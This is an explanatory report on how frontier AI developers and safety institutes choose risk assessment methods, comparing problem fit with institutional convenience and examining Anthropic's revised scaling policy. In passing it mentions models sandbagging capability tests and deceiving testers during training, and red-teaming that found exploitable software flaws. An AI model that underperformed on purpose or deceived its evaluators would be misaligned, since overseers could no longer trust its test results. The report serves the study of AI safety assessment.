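# How AI developers and safety institutes choose their risk assessment methods

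## Frontier AI risk assessment and the methods on offer

A frontier AI risk assessment is a judgement of how much harm an AI model could do and how likely that harm is, made to help someone decide whether to train, release or restrict the model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the current versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion.

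Developers make most of these assessments themselves. Many have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Government safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test frontier models, and developers bring in outside experts and testing firms.

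The result of a risk assessment can determine what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's new model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, the first OpenAI model to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI warned customers the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Assessment would then take place well before any decision about release.

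### From hazard to risk

Safety engineers distinguish several things that people commonly call "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its vocabulary from international safety standards. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a dangerous virus in a laboratory freezer. Likelihood is the chance that harm follows, severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines the two. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a web browser. It is one source of risk, but the resulting harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want, which safeguards stand in their way, and how well their targets defend themselves.

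In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying three quantities: how often someone sets off a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If an AI model doubles the success rate, the expected loss doubles to $20 million. If the developer keeps the same model out of the hands of all 100 groups, the expected loss stays at $10 million, even though the model's capability has not changed.

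AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. US aviation rules, by contrast, limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. Much of what AI companies call risk assessment is, strictly speaking, capability assessment, and a method that is excellent for assessing capabilities can be nearly useless for assessing risk.

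The standards also divide the work into three stages. Assessors identify a risk by describing what could go wrong and how, analyse it by estimating its likelihood and severity, and evaluate it by comparing the result with a limit they set beforehand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places threat modelling, scenario planning and forecasting under identification, and benchmarks, red-teaming and structured polling of experts under analysis and evaluation. The boundaries between stages are loose, but they matter for any claim about which methods are preferred. A company chooses between two methods only where both could do the same job, so one that identifies a risk by threat modelling and analyses it with benchmarks has not shown a preference for either.

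### The five methods

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing probabilities or other estimates from specialists and combining them. Assessors use it when they need to know how likely or how large something is but have little data. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) defines by its repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. It produces numbers with ranges and reasons, but it is slow. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. One attack scenario required 50 estimates from each expert over two rounds, and the paper puts the time commitment at "weeks or months".

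In a scenario workshop, a group develops several possible futures and tests whether plans and present arrangements would cope with them. The workshop produces written scenarios and usually a list of weak points in the plans, but seldom a probability. Ziosi and colleagues cite exercises by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with scenarios ranging from gradual adoption of AI to global catastrophe. A workshop mainly requires people's time, typically a day or two from a dozen or more participants and much longer from the staff who prepare the material.

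Threat modelling means describing who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which of those steps an AI model would make easier. (In cybersecurity, the term usually refers to threats against a system, whereas here the system is the source of the threat.) Assessors use this description to decide what to test. A few specialists can draw one up in days or weeks, though a careful version takes more work. Murray and colleagues consulted four cybersecurity experts several times just to choose which nine attack scenarios to model.

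In benchmark extrapolation, assessors infer a model's present or future risk from its test scores and their trend, comparing its ability with that of earlier models and with some level of concern. Once a test exists, running it on another model usually takes hours or days of computing and very little expert time, so developers can repeat it often. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half by the autumn of 2025. When scores rise this fast, the test soon saturates, meaning that models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule anything out.

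Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or software, to make a model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. It can show whether a particular harm is possible, and it produces concrete findings, such as a safeguard that failed or an attack that worked. It requires skilled labour and access to the model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring testing effort in expert-hours, weighted by the tester's independence and access. Under its placeholder weights, 100 hours from a fully independent tester count as 100 with access to the model's internals and as 20 through an ordinary public interface. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. An uplift trial is a related method that compares how well people do a risky task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without an AI model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling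 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials as the three main ways of testing for misuse.

### One cyberattack, five kinds of answer

One question in frontier AI risk assessment is how much worse an AI model makes an attack in which a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through an internet-facing application, steals its data, locks its computers and demands a ransom. The study by Murray and colleagues includes this case and combines three of the methods.

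The team first built a threat model from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to the next. They kept only the tactics the attack requires. Because the group must succeed at every step, its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, given success at the one before. To use invented numbers again, an attacker with an 80% chance at each of five steps has a 33% chance overall, while modest help that raises each step to 90% nearly doubles the overall chance, to 59%. The threat model identifies where such help would matter, but not whether any AI model can provide it.

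The team used benchmark scores for this. BountyBench tests whether a model can detect, exploit or patch 40 real software flaws. The best AI agent of the time scored 12.5%. That result is repeatable, but ransomware losses can't be inferred from it alone. Neither of the study's two benchmarks tests social engineering (tricking people), which many real attacks depend on.

In the expert elicitation, the nine experts estimated how many groups would attack, how often, how successfully and at what cost to the victim, if attackers had a model able to solve a given benchmark task. The result is a wide range of possible annual losses in dollars. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the probabilities, and one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. The team also had a language model stand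 in for the experts, and in places the human panel's estimate of the added risk was more than ten times higher than the model's. Seven of the study's nine scenarios came out riskier with the AI of late 2025, but the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

Red-teaming would give more direct evidence. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Such tests show that the model has the ability without any need to extrapolate, but they leave open how many criminals would get to use it and what they would do with it.

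In a scenario workshop, participants would instead start with a hypothetical situation. They might suppose that attacks on small companies triple within six months, insurers withdraw cover, and a rival releases a similar model without safeguards. They would then discuss whether the developer's plan for restricting access still makes sense. They would end up with a better plan or a new concern, but not an estimate of how likely these events are.

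In practice, developers use methods in sequence. OpenAI's framework begins with scalable tests, which can help to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Red-teaming by experts, consultation and "resource-intensive" outside evaluations follow. The assessment of Astra roughly followed this sequence. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level, and in September, with more evidence, it concluded that the model had reached it. A developer might run cheap tests first, and expensive ones when those are inconclusive, either to assess risk carefully or to save money.

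### Problem fit and institutional convenience

An organisation may choose a method for problem fit, because it suits the risk and the question asked about it, or for institutional convenience, because it suits the organisation's budget, schedule, skills, habits or interests. Convenience can be a legitimate reason. Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic tests are often slow and costly, and that in areas touching national security they can be dangerous to run. But they also describe supposedly external audits in which the developer picks the assessor, pays for the work and sets its scope. These conditions can favour fast, scalable, quantitative techniques over slower inquiry into how people use a system.

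Asking organisations why they chose a method is of limited use. Their published documents give reasons, which may or may not be the real ones. A company that relied on benchmarks because they were cheap would be unlikely to say so, and organisations have readers to satisfy when they write these documents. OpenAI, for example, describes its framework as an explanation of how it meets its regulatory obligations. What an organisation does, and when that changes, is better evidence, and the two explanations imply different behaviour.

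| Test | If problem fit decides | If institutional convenience decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do different organisations assess the same risk in the same way? | Largely yes | No; methods follow each organisation's means and habits |
| 2. Does one organisation assess different risks in different ways? | Yes, where the risks differ in kind | Not much; the house method turns up everywhere |
| 3. Does the method change when the consequences for the organisation change and the risk does not? | No | Yes |
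| 4. When a method stops informing, or a better one exists, does the organisation switch? | Yes, fairly soon | Late, or only under pressure |

Comparing companies' methods can't by itself show why they chose them. METR finds that the policies of xAI and of Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a study in which companies' red-teaming differed in who did it, with what resources, and which decisions it informed. These differences suggest that companies choose methods for convenience, but they could also arise because a coding model and a general chatbot pose different risks under the same name. A fair comparison therefore has to match the models and the way people access them. Agreement between companies can also mislead, since they copy one another and are subject to the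 same laws.

OpenAI offers a first result on the second test. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It doesn't yet do so for harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand. It says that nobody can fully study nuclear risks outside a classified setting, a constraint that comes with the subject. Its preference for monitoring manipulation is harder to interpret. Influence campaigns do happen outside the laboratory, but monitoring after release also never delays a launch.

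The third test comes closest to an experiment. A new legal duty, a rival's release or new funding can change what an organisation gains or loses from an assessment while the model and its possible misuse stay the same. If the organisation then changes its method, a change in risk cannot be the reason. Such cases are hard to find because models improve within months, so the risk rarely stays constant for long enough.

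For the fourth, we can count from the date a benchmark saturates, meaning that most models score near the top. A developer that cares about the answer then has reason to replace the benchmark. Some delay is innocent, because a harder test takes time to build and needs qualified people to run it. The length of the delay matters, and so does whether the developer keeps citing the old scores as reassurance in the meantime.

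## The view that the risk decides the method

Risk assessment methods provide different kinds of information, so an organisation that picks the wrong one may learn nothing about the risk that concerns it. A company can't learn from a benchmark how its rivals will react to a release. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help won't show whether the model would evade its developer's control. On this view, assessors can rule out most methods once they know what the harm is and what someone needs to find out about it. Even a purely self-interested company has some reason to choose this way, because an uninformative assessment costs money and leaves the company exposed to the harm.

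### Ten factors in an international standard

Engineers and safety managers had to choose risk assessment methods long before AI developers did. One of their leading references is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Risk management* (2019), usually cited as IEC 31010:2019. It describes about 40 techniques, from brainstorming to Monte Carlo simulation (running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs). The standard, which Malaysia adopted unchanged in Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), lists ten factors for assessors to consider when choosing a technique.

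Four of the ten factors describe the problem: the purpose of the assessment, the operating environment and scenario, the complexity of the situation, and the importance of the decision, including the consequences of a wrong one. Three describe resources: the time left before the decision, the information, and the expertise. The other three describe what people require of the result: the needs of stakeholders, any legal or contractual requirements, and any criteria already set for the decision. The standard lists the factors without grouping them, and information fits both of the first two groups. Whether a company lacks information can depend on the company, which may never have collected any, or on the risk, since the event may never have happened.

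Time and expertise are on the list, so a limited budget is not by itself a sign of institutional convenience. The standard recommends scaling the number and type of techniques to the significance of the decision, within the limits of time and other resources. An organisation with only two specialists and a spare week is still choosing its method to suit the problem if it picks the most informative one they can carry out. But the list covers information and expertise that an organisation has or can obtain, so a developer that could hire virologists and doesn't cannot justify its choice of method by its lack of them.

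The order in which an organisation considers these factors matters too. *Development of modelling method selection tool for health services management* describes a tool whose users first discard the methods that don't suit the problem, then compare the rest by time, money, knowledge and data. In its example, a health care team wants to identify hazards in a new service and see how that service would interact with existing ones. Seven methods fit. The team has few numbers but knows the problem fairly well, which favours influence diagrams or issue maps. These take hours to months and cost tens to hundreds of pounds. The team uses its budget only to choose among methods that could all do the job. Had it started from the budget, it might have chosen a cheap method that could not detect interactions at all. It would then have chosen for convenience, which would be harmful if it went on to report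 that it had found no hazards.

Under the standard, the choice of method also depends on how well people understand the risk. When a situation is familiar and the stakes are low, established rules are usually enough. For very novel or complex issues, IEC warns that conventional techniques might not be "useful or meaningful", and suggests combining several techniques that each give a partial understanding, then making a judgement that takes account of social values. The techniques work best between these extremes. Ransomware falls in this middle range because it has a long record of attacks, while a model escaping human control is much nearer the novel end. A developer may therefore have good reason to use one well-tested method for ransomware and several partial methods for loss of control.

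Poor data does not settle the choice between qualitative and quantitative methods. Standards Malaysia bases that choice mainly on which form of output is most useful to stakeholders and on how available and reliable the data is. Quantitative techniques generally need good data, but working through a calculation can improve understanding even when the resulting number is uncertain.

### Ten techniques from other industries

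Koessler and Schuett (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks.) They started with the IEC list and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100 candidates.

They then narrowed the list to techniques suited to catastrophic AI risks. They dropped techniques that cover only business risks, because catastrophic risks affect all of society, and techniques that neglect extreme outcomes, because catastrophes are improbable but severe. They also excluded techniques for checking that people perform routine tasks reliably, and many designed for hardware failures, because neither kind of failure seemed likely to lead to an AI catastrophe at the time. Among the rest, they favoured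 techniques that handle complex interactions, combine the views of different people and clarify future developments. They preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones, reasoning that the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is especially hard to estimate.

Koessler and Schuett excluded all but ten techniques, but their reasons for doing so can stop applying. They say that companies should reconsider the techniques for human reliability if employees come to oversee a dangerous AI system, and those for hardware if hardware becomes part of the safeguards. This fits the view that the risk decides the method, because the choice of method changes when the risk does.

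| Technique | When to use it | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | To explore how AI progress, the market or world politics may develop, and to prepare for emergencies such as a leaked model | Recommended |
| Fishbone method (a diagram that traces an event back to its causes) | To find the sources of a dangerous ability, or of an accident during training or testing | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Continuously, with regular updates, to find gaps in the list of known risks | Strongly recommended |
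| Causal mapping | When causes interact or feed back on one another, as in competition between developers | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Before especially important decisions, such as a release, to estimate likelihoods | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | When the likelihood of one event depends on whether others occur | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | To examine the safeguards that should prevent an event or limit its consequences | Recommended |
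| System-theoretic process analysis | To find out how controls in a complex system could fail to have the desired effect | Encouraged |
| Checklists | For routine decisions that add up and that staff can evaluate locally | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | To compare risks by likelihood and consequence and set priorities | Strongly recommended |

Some questions call for a particular method. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted, among other things, that delaying the release would reduce competitive pressure. No test of the model could have produced that forecast. For such questions, Koessler and Schuett suggest using the Delphi technique to estimate the chance that competitors will release similar models or that new companies will enter the market.

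Still, the paper matches techniques to risks only loosely. It gives no specific conditions for using any of the techniques, and advises companies to use several in each situation. It covers only general techniques from outside AI and information security, so it leaves out red-teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities, though it says companies need capability tests too. The table sorts techniques mainly by the question someone is asking, such as what could go wrong, how likely it is, or whether the safeguards would hold. A company could reasonably ask the same questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and use the same techniques for both. So if a developer assesses two risks in the same way, that counts against problem fit only if the risks raise different questions.

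### Three kinds of capability assessment

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of frontier AI developers. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) comes closer to what developers do, and distinguishes three common ways to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. It can call the risk acceptable if the new model is broadly weaker than one it judged safe without safeguards, or if the new model is about as capable as one it made safe with safeguards and it will use the same safeguards again. For a valid comparison, the benchmarks must correlate with broader abilities and still distinguish between the models. Testers must prompt all the models in the same way, check that the test questions were not in the training data, and make sure that low scores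 do not come from refusals or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). The comparison becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold of concern, where a small gain in score may correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability. It can also miss new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer, that the benchmarks were not built to detect.

A bottleneck assessment tests a model for a specific ability that experts think attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm. For example, if novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can supply those skills. The result is valid only if the experts have identified a real bottleneck, the test is a good proxy for it, and the difficulty is calibrated, for instance against human specialists. Testers also have to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic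 attacker would, which often means testing a version that refuses less. A model that fails the test may still pass it later with better tools, and an attacker might combine two models that would each fail alone.

A threat simulation assessment simulates a large part of the harmful scenario. In an uplift trial, for example, novices might attempt a safe stand-in for the core steps of a biological attack. For risks from a model acting alone, testers might check whether it can find and exploit new flaws in an isolated software environment from start to finish. Validity depends on realism and, in trials with people, on a suitable control group, random assignment and enough participants. Small trials can miss a real effect, and well-equipped ones can overstate the danger because they give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to find.

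Relative assessments, bottleneck assessments and simulations take progressively more effort, and each avoids some of the assumptions of the one before. A relative assessment relies on the earlier verdict about the older model and on the link between scores and danger. A bottleneck assessment needs neither, but relies on the experts' account of what stops attackers. A simulation doesn't depend on there being a single bottleneck, but relies on its stand-in resembling the real thing. Frontier Model Forum estimates that relative assessments take days and that bottleneck assessments near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions. It calls simulations "extremely resource intensive" and says they may not be feasible for every model.

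The type of risk also affects when to test. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so a developer can assess it shortly before then. A model could be dangerous during training if it deceives its testers, acts on its own, or might be stolen by a sophisticated adversary. Testing for these dangers only in the last two weeks before launch is too late.

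### Cheap tests first

These differences in cost and strength are an argument for using the more expensive methods only when the cheaper ones aren't enough. The Frontier Model Forum suggests relative assessments for models well below the frontier, bottleneck assessments where a comparison can't establish that the risk is low, and simulations where no bottleneck remains. This sequence saves money and may also be the best use of limited expert time.

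Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A cheap test costs 1 unit and flags 95% of dangerous models, but also 40% of harmless ones. A follow-up trial costs 50 units and, for simplicity, always gives the right answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.0475 / 0.4275 ≈ 11%.

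Of 2,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. The cheap test would flag 95 of these and 760 of the harmless ones, so the developer would need to run the trial on 855 models, or about 43%. Of the 1,145 models that pass the cheap test, five would be dangerous, or about 0.4%. Testing this way would cost 44,750 units, an average of about 22 per model, whereas running the trial on every model would cost 100,000.

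Trials are also more efficient when limited to the flagged models, where the developer spends 450 units for each dangerous model it finds. To find the five it missed, it would have to run trials on all 1,145 models that passed, spending 11,450 units for each dangerous one found. It should do so if a missed model would cause damage worth more than 11,450 units, even though only 0.4% of the models that passed are dangerous. Escalation is therefore easiest to defend for moderate harms and hardest for catastrophes, which are the main subject of the safety frameworks.

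The argument also depends on the cheap test distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones. As models improve, harmless ones start to get high scores too. The first two rows of the table keep the other invented numbers unchanged, and in the last row the test flags every model.

| Harmless models flagged | All models flagged | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after a pass | Average cost per model |
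|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 11% | 0.4% | 22 units |
| 80% | 81% | 6% | 1.3% | 41 units |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | No model passes | 51 units |

The argument fails in the last row. A flag leaves the probability unchanged at 5%, and the developer spends 51 units per model to learn what it could have learned from the trial alone for 50. This is saturation, and the developer can no longer justify the cheap test as a first step. It can build a harder test, run the trial on every model, or assume the worst and apply safeguards without waiting for a trial. Frontier Model Forum allows for this last option, with detailed assessment continuing alongside a limited release. It may be the sensible choice if the safeguards cost less than the trial.

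A pass can become much less reassuring well before the test saturates. If the models under test are more advanced and the starting probability is 30% instead of 5%, a model that passes has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, about eight times as high as before. The chance is also 3.4% if the starting probability stays at 5% but sandbagging or weak prompting means that the test catches only 60% of dangerous models. A developer also has to run trials on some of the models that passed, or it will never learn how many dangerous ones its screening test misses. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that an uplift trial can be worthwhile at various stages, whatever other assessments a developer has done, to check the developer's assumptions about bottlenecks.

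### From advice to practice

This guidance shows that organisations could match their methods to the risk, but not that any of them did. The IEC standard makes no recommendation about how effective any technique is in given circumstances, a disclaimer that BSI, the British standards body, repeats in its public summary. Because the ten factors have no weights, an organisation could also use them to justify almost any choice after the fact. For example, a company could cite the time available to defend a preference for benchmarks, or the complexity of the situation to defend a preference for expert panels. IEC notes that human factors influence how people select and apply techniques.

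The work on AI has the same limitation. Koessler and Schuett were advising companies. They assumed that some companies already used some of the techniques, expected gaps, and found no public information on whether the companies had typologies of catastrophic risks. The Frontier Model Forum describes the field as a whole, not any single organisation's methods. Much of its account concerns what developers "may" do, and its members are the companies whose motives are in question. It lists resource constraints, expected capabilities and the planned release among the influences on developers' choice of methods, but does not say how much each one matters.

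At least one paper outside AI describes an actual selection. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* starts from the IEC list, notes that the list does not specify which techniques suit human-robot collaboration, and chooses a complementary set by criteria such as the ability to capture the sequence of a work task and to identify hazardous situations. This shows that people can use the standard as intended, but the researchers were designing a method for publication, and no product depended on the result.

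For AI developers, the escalation argument can at least be tested. If the risk decides the method, developers should run expensive trials when cheap tests are inconclusive, even if a launch date is close. A developer that releases a flagged model without a trial may have put strong safeguards in place instead, so the release alone doesn't prove that it chose its method for convenience. The choice is much harder to explain by the risk if the developer has done neither, or if it has raised the score at which a model is flagged without new evidence that the old one was too low.

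## The view that the institution decides the method

On this view, institutional pressures determine the method, and the organisation finds reasons related to the risk afterwards. A developer may know which method suits a risk and still use another because its staff already have the skills and tools for it, because regulators and investors will read the results, or because some results would be very expensive. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Organisation theorists described similar behaviour in universities, companies and government agencies decades before frontier AI existed.

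### Four theories from outside AI

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, describe organisations with inconsistent goals, methods their own members do not understand, and people who come and go. They think every organisation is partly like this some of the time. In such organisations, problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision arrive more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which of them happen to coincide. Managers may adopt an office computer, for example, not only because they need a better payroll system but because the computer is already "an answer actively looking for a question". A solution can therefore exist before anyone has the problem it solves.

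They then simulated 324 variations of an organisation with ten decisions to make and 20 problems to solve. In each period, people and problems moved to whichever available decision was closest to completion. On average, the organisation made nine of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of the decisions it made solved any problem. It made the rest before any problem was attached to them, or after the problems had moved to another decision. The share of decisions that solved problems was 55% under a light workload, 30% under a moderate one and 36% under a heavy one. The share was higher when each problem could attach to only one decision (58%) than when any problem could attach to any decision (26%), although problems then went unattended for longer.

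Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a developer with a benchmarking team will use benchmarks to assess every new risk. It also predicts that a faster release schedule will lead to more assessments that finish on time without answering the question. The simulation gives some support to the prediction about schedules, at least for an imaginary organisation based on studies of universities. It doesn't test the prediction about benchmarks, because Cohen and colleagues didn't model how particular solutions are matched to particular problems.

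*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) explains why organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and other powerful bodies force them to, their professional staff share training and standards, and they copy one another when they are unsure what works. If this is right, AI developers' methods should converge most where the evidence is weakest, so agreement among them would be little evidence that a method suits the risk.

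The spread of safety frameworks fits this account fairly well. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. These frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Professional networks also played a part, since METR helped to develop the idea and promoted it to companies. But good ideas also spread by copying, and the copying is incomplete, since xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmarks.

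The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage risks to themselves, such as blame and reputational damage, alongside or instead of risks to the public. An AI developer that behaves this way will prefer methods that leave a defensible record, such as running listed tests and comparing the scores with stated thresholds. An expert's judgement that a model seemed dangerous is harder to defend if it was wrong, and a record that the company ignored a correct warning would be embarrassing.

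In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters such as very large oil spills and nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of these events to know whether the plans would work. Clarke called the plans "fantasy documents" because their main use was to persuade the public that experts had the danger under control. For AI, this suggests that developers will make confident commitments about future models without knowing how to keep them, and that this will become obvious only when those models are close to being built.

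### What a declaration would have cost Anthropic

The most detailed inside account of such pressure comes from Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of these frameworks with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity, explains why he spent about a year pushing the company to replace its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

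The old policy paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. A footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors weren't adopting equivalent ones. Still, many readers and some employees took the commitment to pause as binding.

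Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching two of the thresholds ahead within two years. These were CBRN-4, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. People in the company generally understood that the safeguards would have to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause, potentially for years, or restrictions that amounted to one. He also thought the public would benefit little if Anthropic alone paused, because competitors would carry on.

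Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky says this put "distortive pressures" on risk assessment. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the pressure existed. He was well placed to notice it, and admitting it does not obviously benefit the company, although the pressure helps to justify the new policy, of which he was the leading advocate. His account is much weaker evidence that the pressure had no effect, because an employee would have strong reasons not to say publicly that colleagues had misjudged a catastrophic risk.

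Karnofsky's account is also about pressure on conclusions rather than on the choice of method. The two are connected because assessors decide how hard to push a model during testing, which experts to consult and how much doubt to accept, and a company that fears a particular answer has a reason to prefer methods that leave these decisions open. But Karnofsky doesn't describe Anthropic rejecting a method because of the answer it might give.

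Even honest assessors would respond to the cost of a declaration. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *c* the cost of declaring this wrongly, and *m* the cost of failing to declare it when it is true. Declaring is the cheaper choice on average when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

Suppose *m* is 9. If a wrong declaration does 1 unit of harm, because it only leads to some unnecessary safeguards, the company should declare at any probability above 10%. If it does 81 units, because it leads to a long and unnecessary pause, the company should wait until the probability exceeds 90%. The model and the evidence are the same in both cases. It can be reasonable to demand more evidence before taking a step that would do more harm if it were a mistake. The problem with the old policy was that it combined the estimate and the decision,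 so an outsider who saw no declaration couldn't tell whether Anthropic put the probability at 5% or 80%.

Anthropic's conduct at the lower level fits this reasoning. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. Anthropic could act on doubt at ASL-3 because the safeguards were achievable, whereas acting on the same degree of doubt at the next level would have meant stopping.

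The safeguards for that next level also resemble what Clarke described. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined them. A critic who commented on Karnofsky's post recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that the company could not make itself secure against state-backed hackers, and says that nearly all of them dismissed the objection. Karnofsky had also doubted that such security was possible if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway because he thought companies should first agree on what was desirable and work out the rest later. This motive is more innocent than a wish to reassure people, but outsiders who relied on the commitment were no better off.

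Attaching consequences to an assessment did have benefits. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on certain dangerous topics. A public commitment helped secure the cooperation this work needed from many teams with other priorities. He concludes that such commitments work when the target is ambitious but achievable, and distort judgement when it is out of reach.

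### Separating the assessment from the pause

Anthropic released version 3 of the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause. It turned the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would adopt itself if other companies did or if it had a clear lead. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. It moved its plans for further safeguards to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it can miss without having to stop work.

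Anthropic moved its assessments to Risk Reports, which it committed to publishing every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risk. They give estimates of the overall risk and of how much Anthropic's models add to it, along with the company's reasons for proceeding. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the required standard. In a Risk Report, it only has to describe the level of risk, whatever that is, and Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier.

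This is close to the test in which the consequences for an organisation change but the risk does not. Anthropic's models were no more dangerous on 25 February than two days earlier, but an unwelcome finding would now have much milder consequences for the company. The form of its assessments changed at the same time, as the institutional view predicts. The change in consequences may not explain the change in the reports, though, because the same people designed both together and might have wanted better reports anyway.

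Some of the other changes reduced what Anthropic had to assess. The old policy had a lower threshold for AI research, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it obliged the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3 has a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, and no such obligation. Version 3 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks, as well as cyber operations, which had been under "active assessment" but were never a full category. Williams and Freund find no explanation for these removals and suggest that Anthropic may consider the risks unlikely to be catastrophic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a blog post, suggests that Anthropic may have dropped cyber operations because its models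 would now pass every test. Either explanation is possible, but OpenAI later treated cyber operations as its first Critical risk, and it is harder to judge why the two companies differ because Anthropic gave no reasons.

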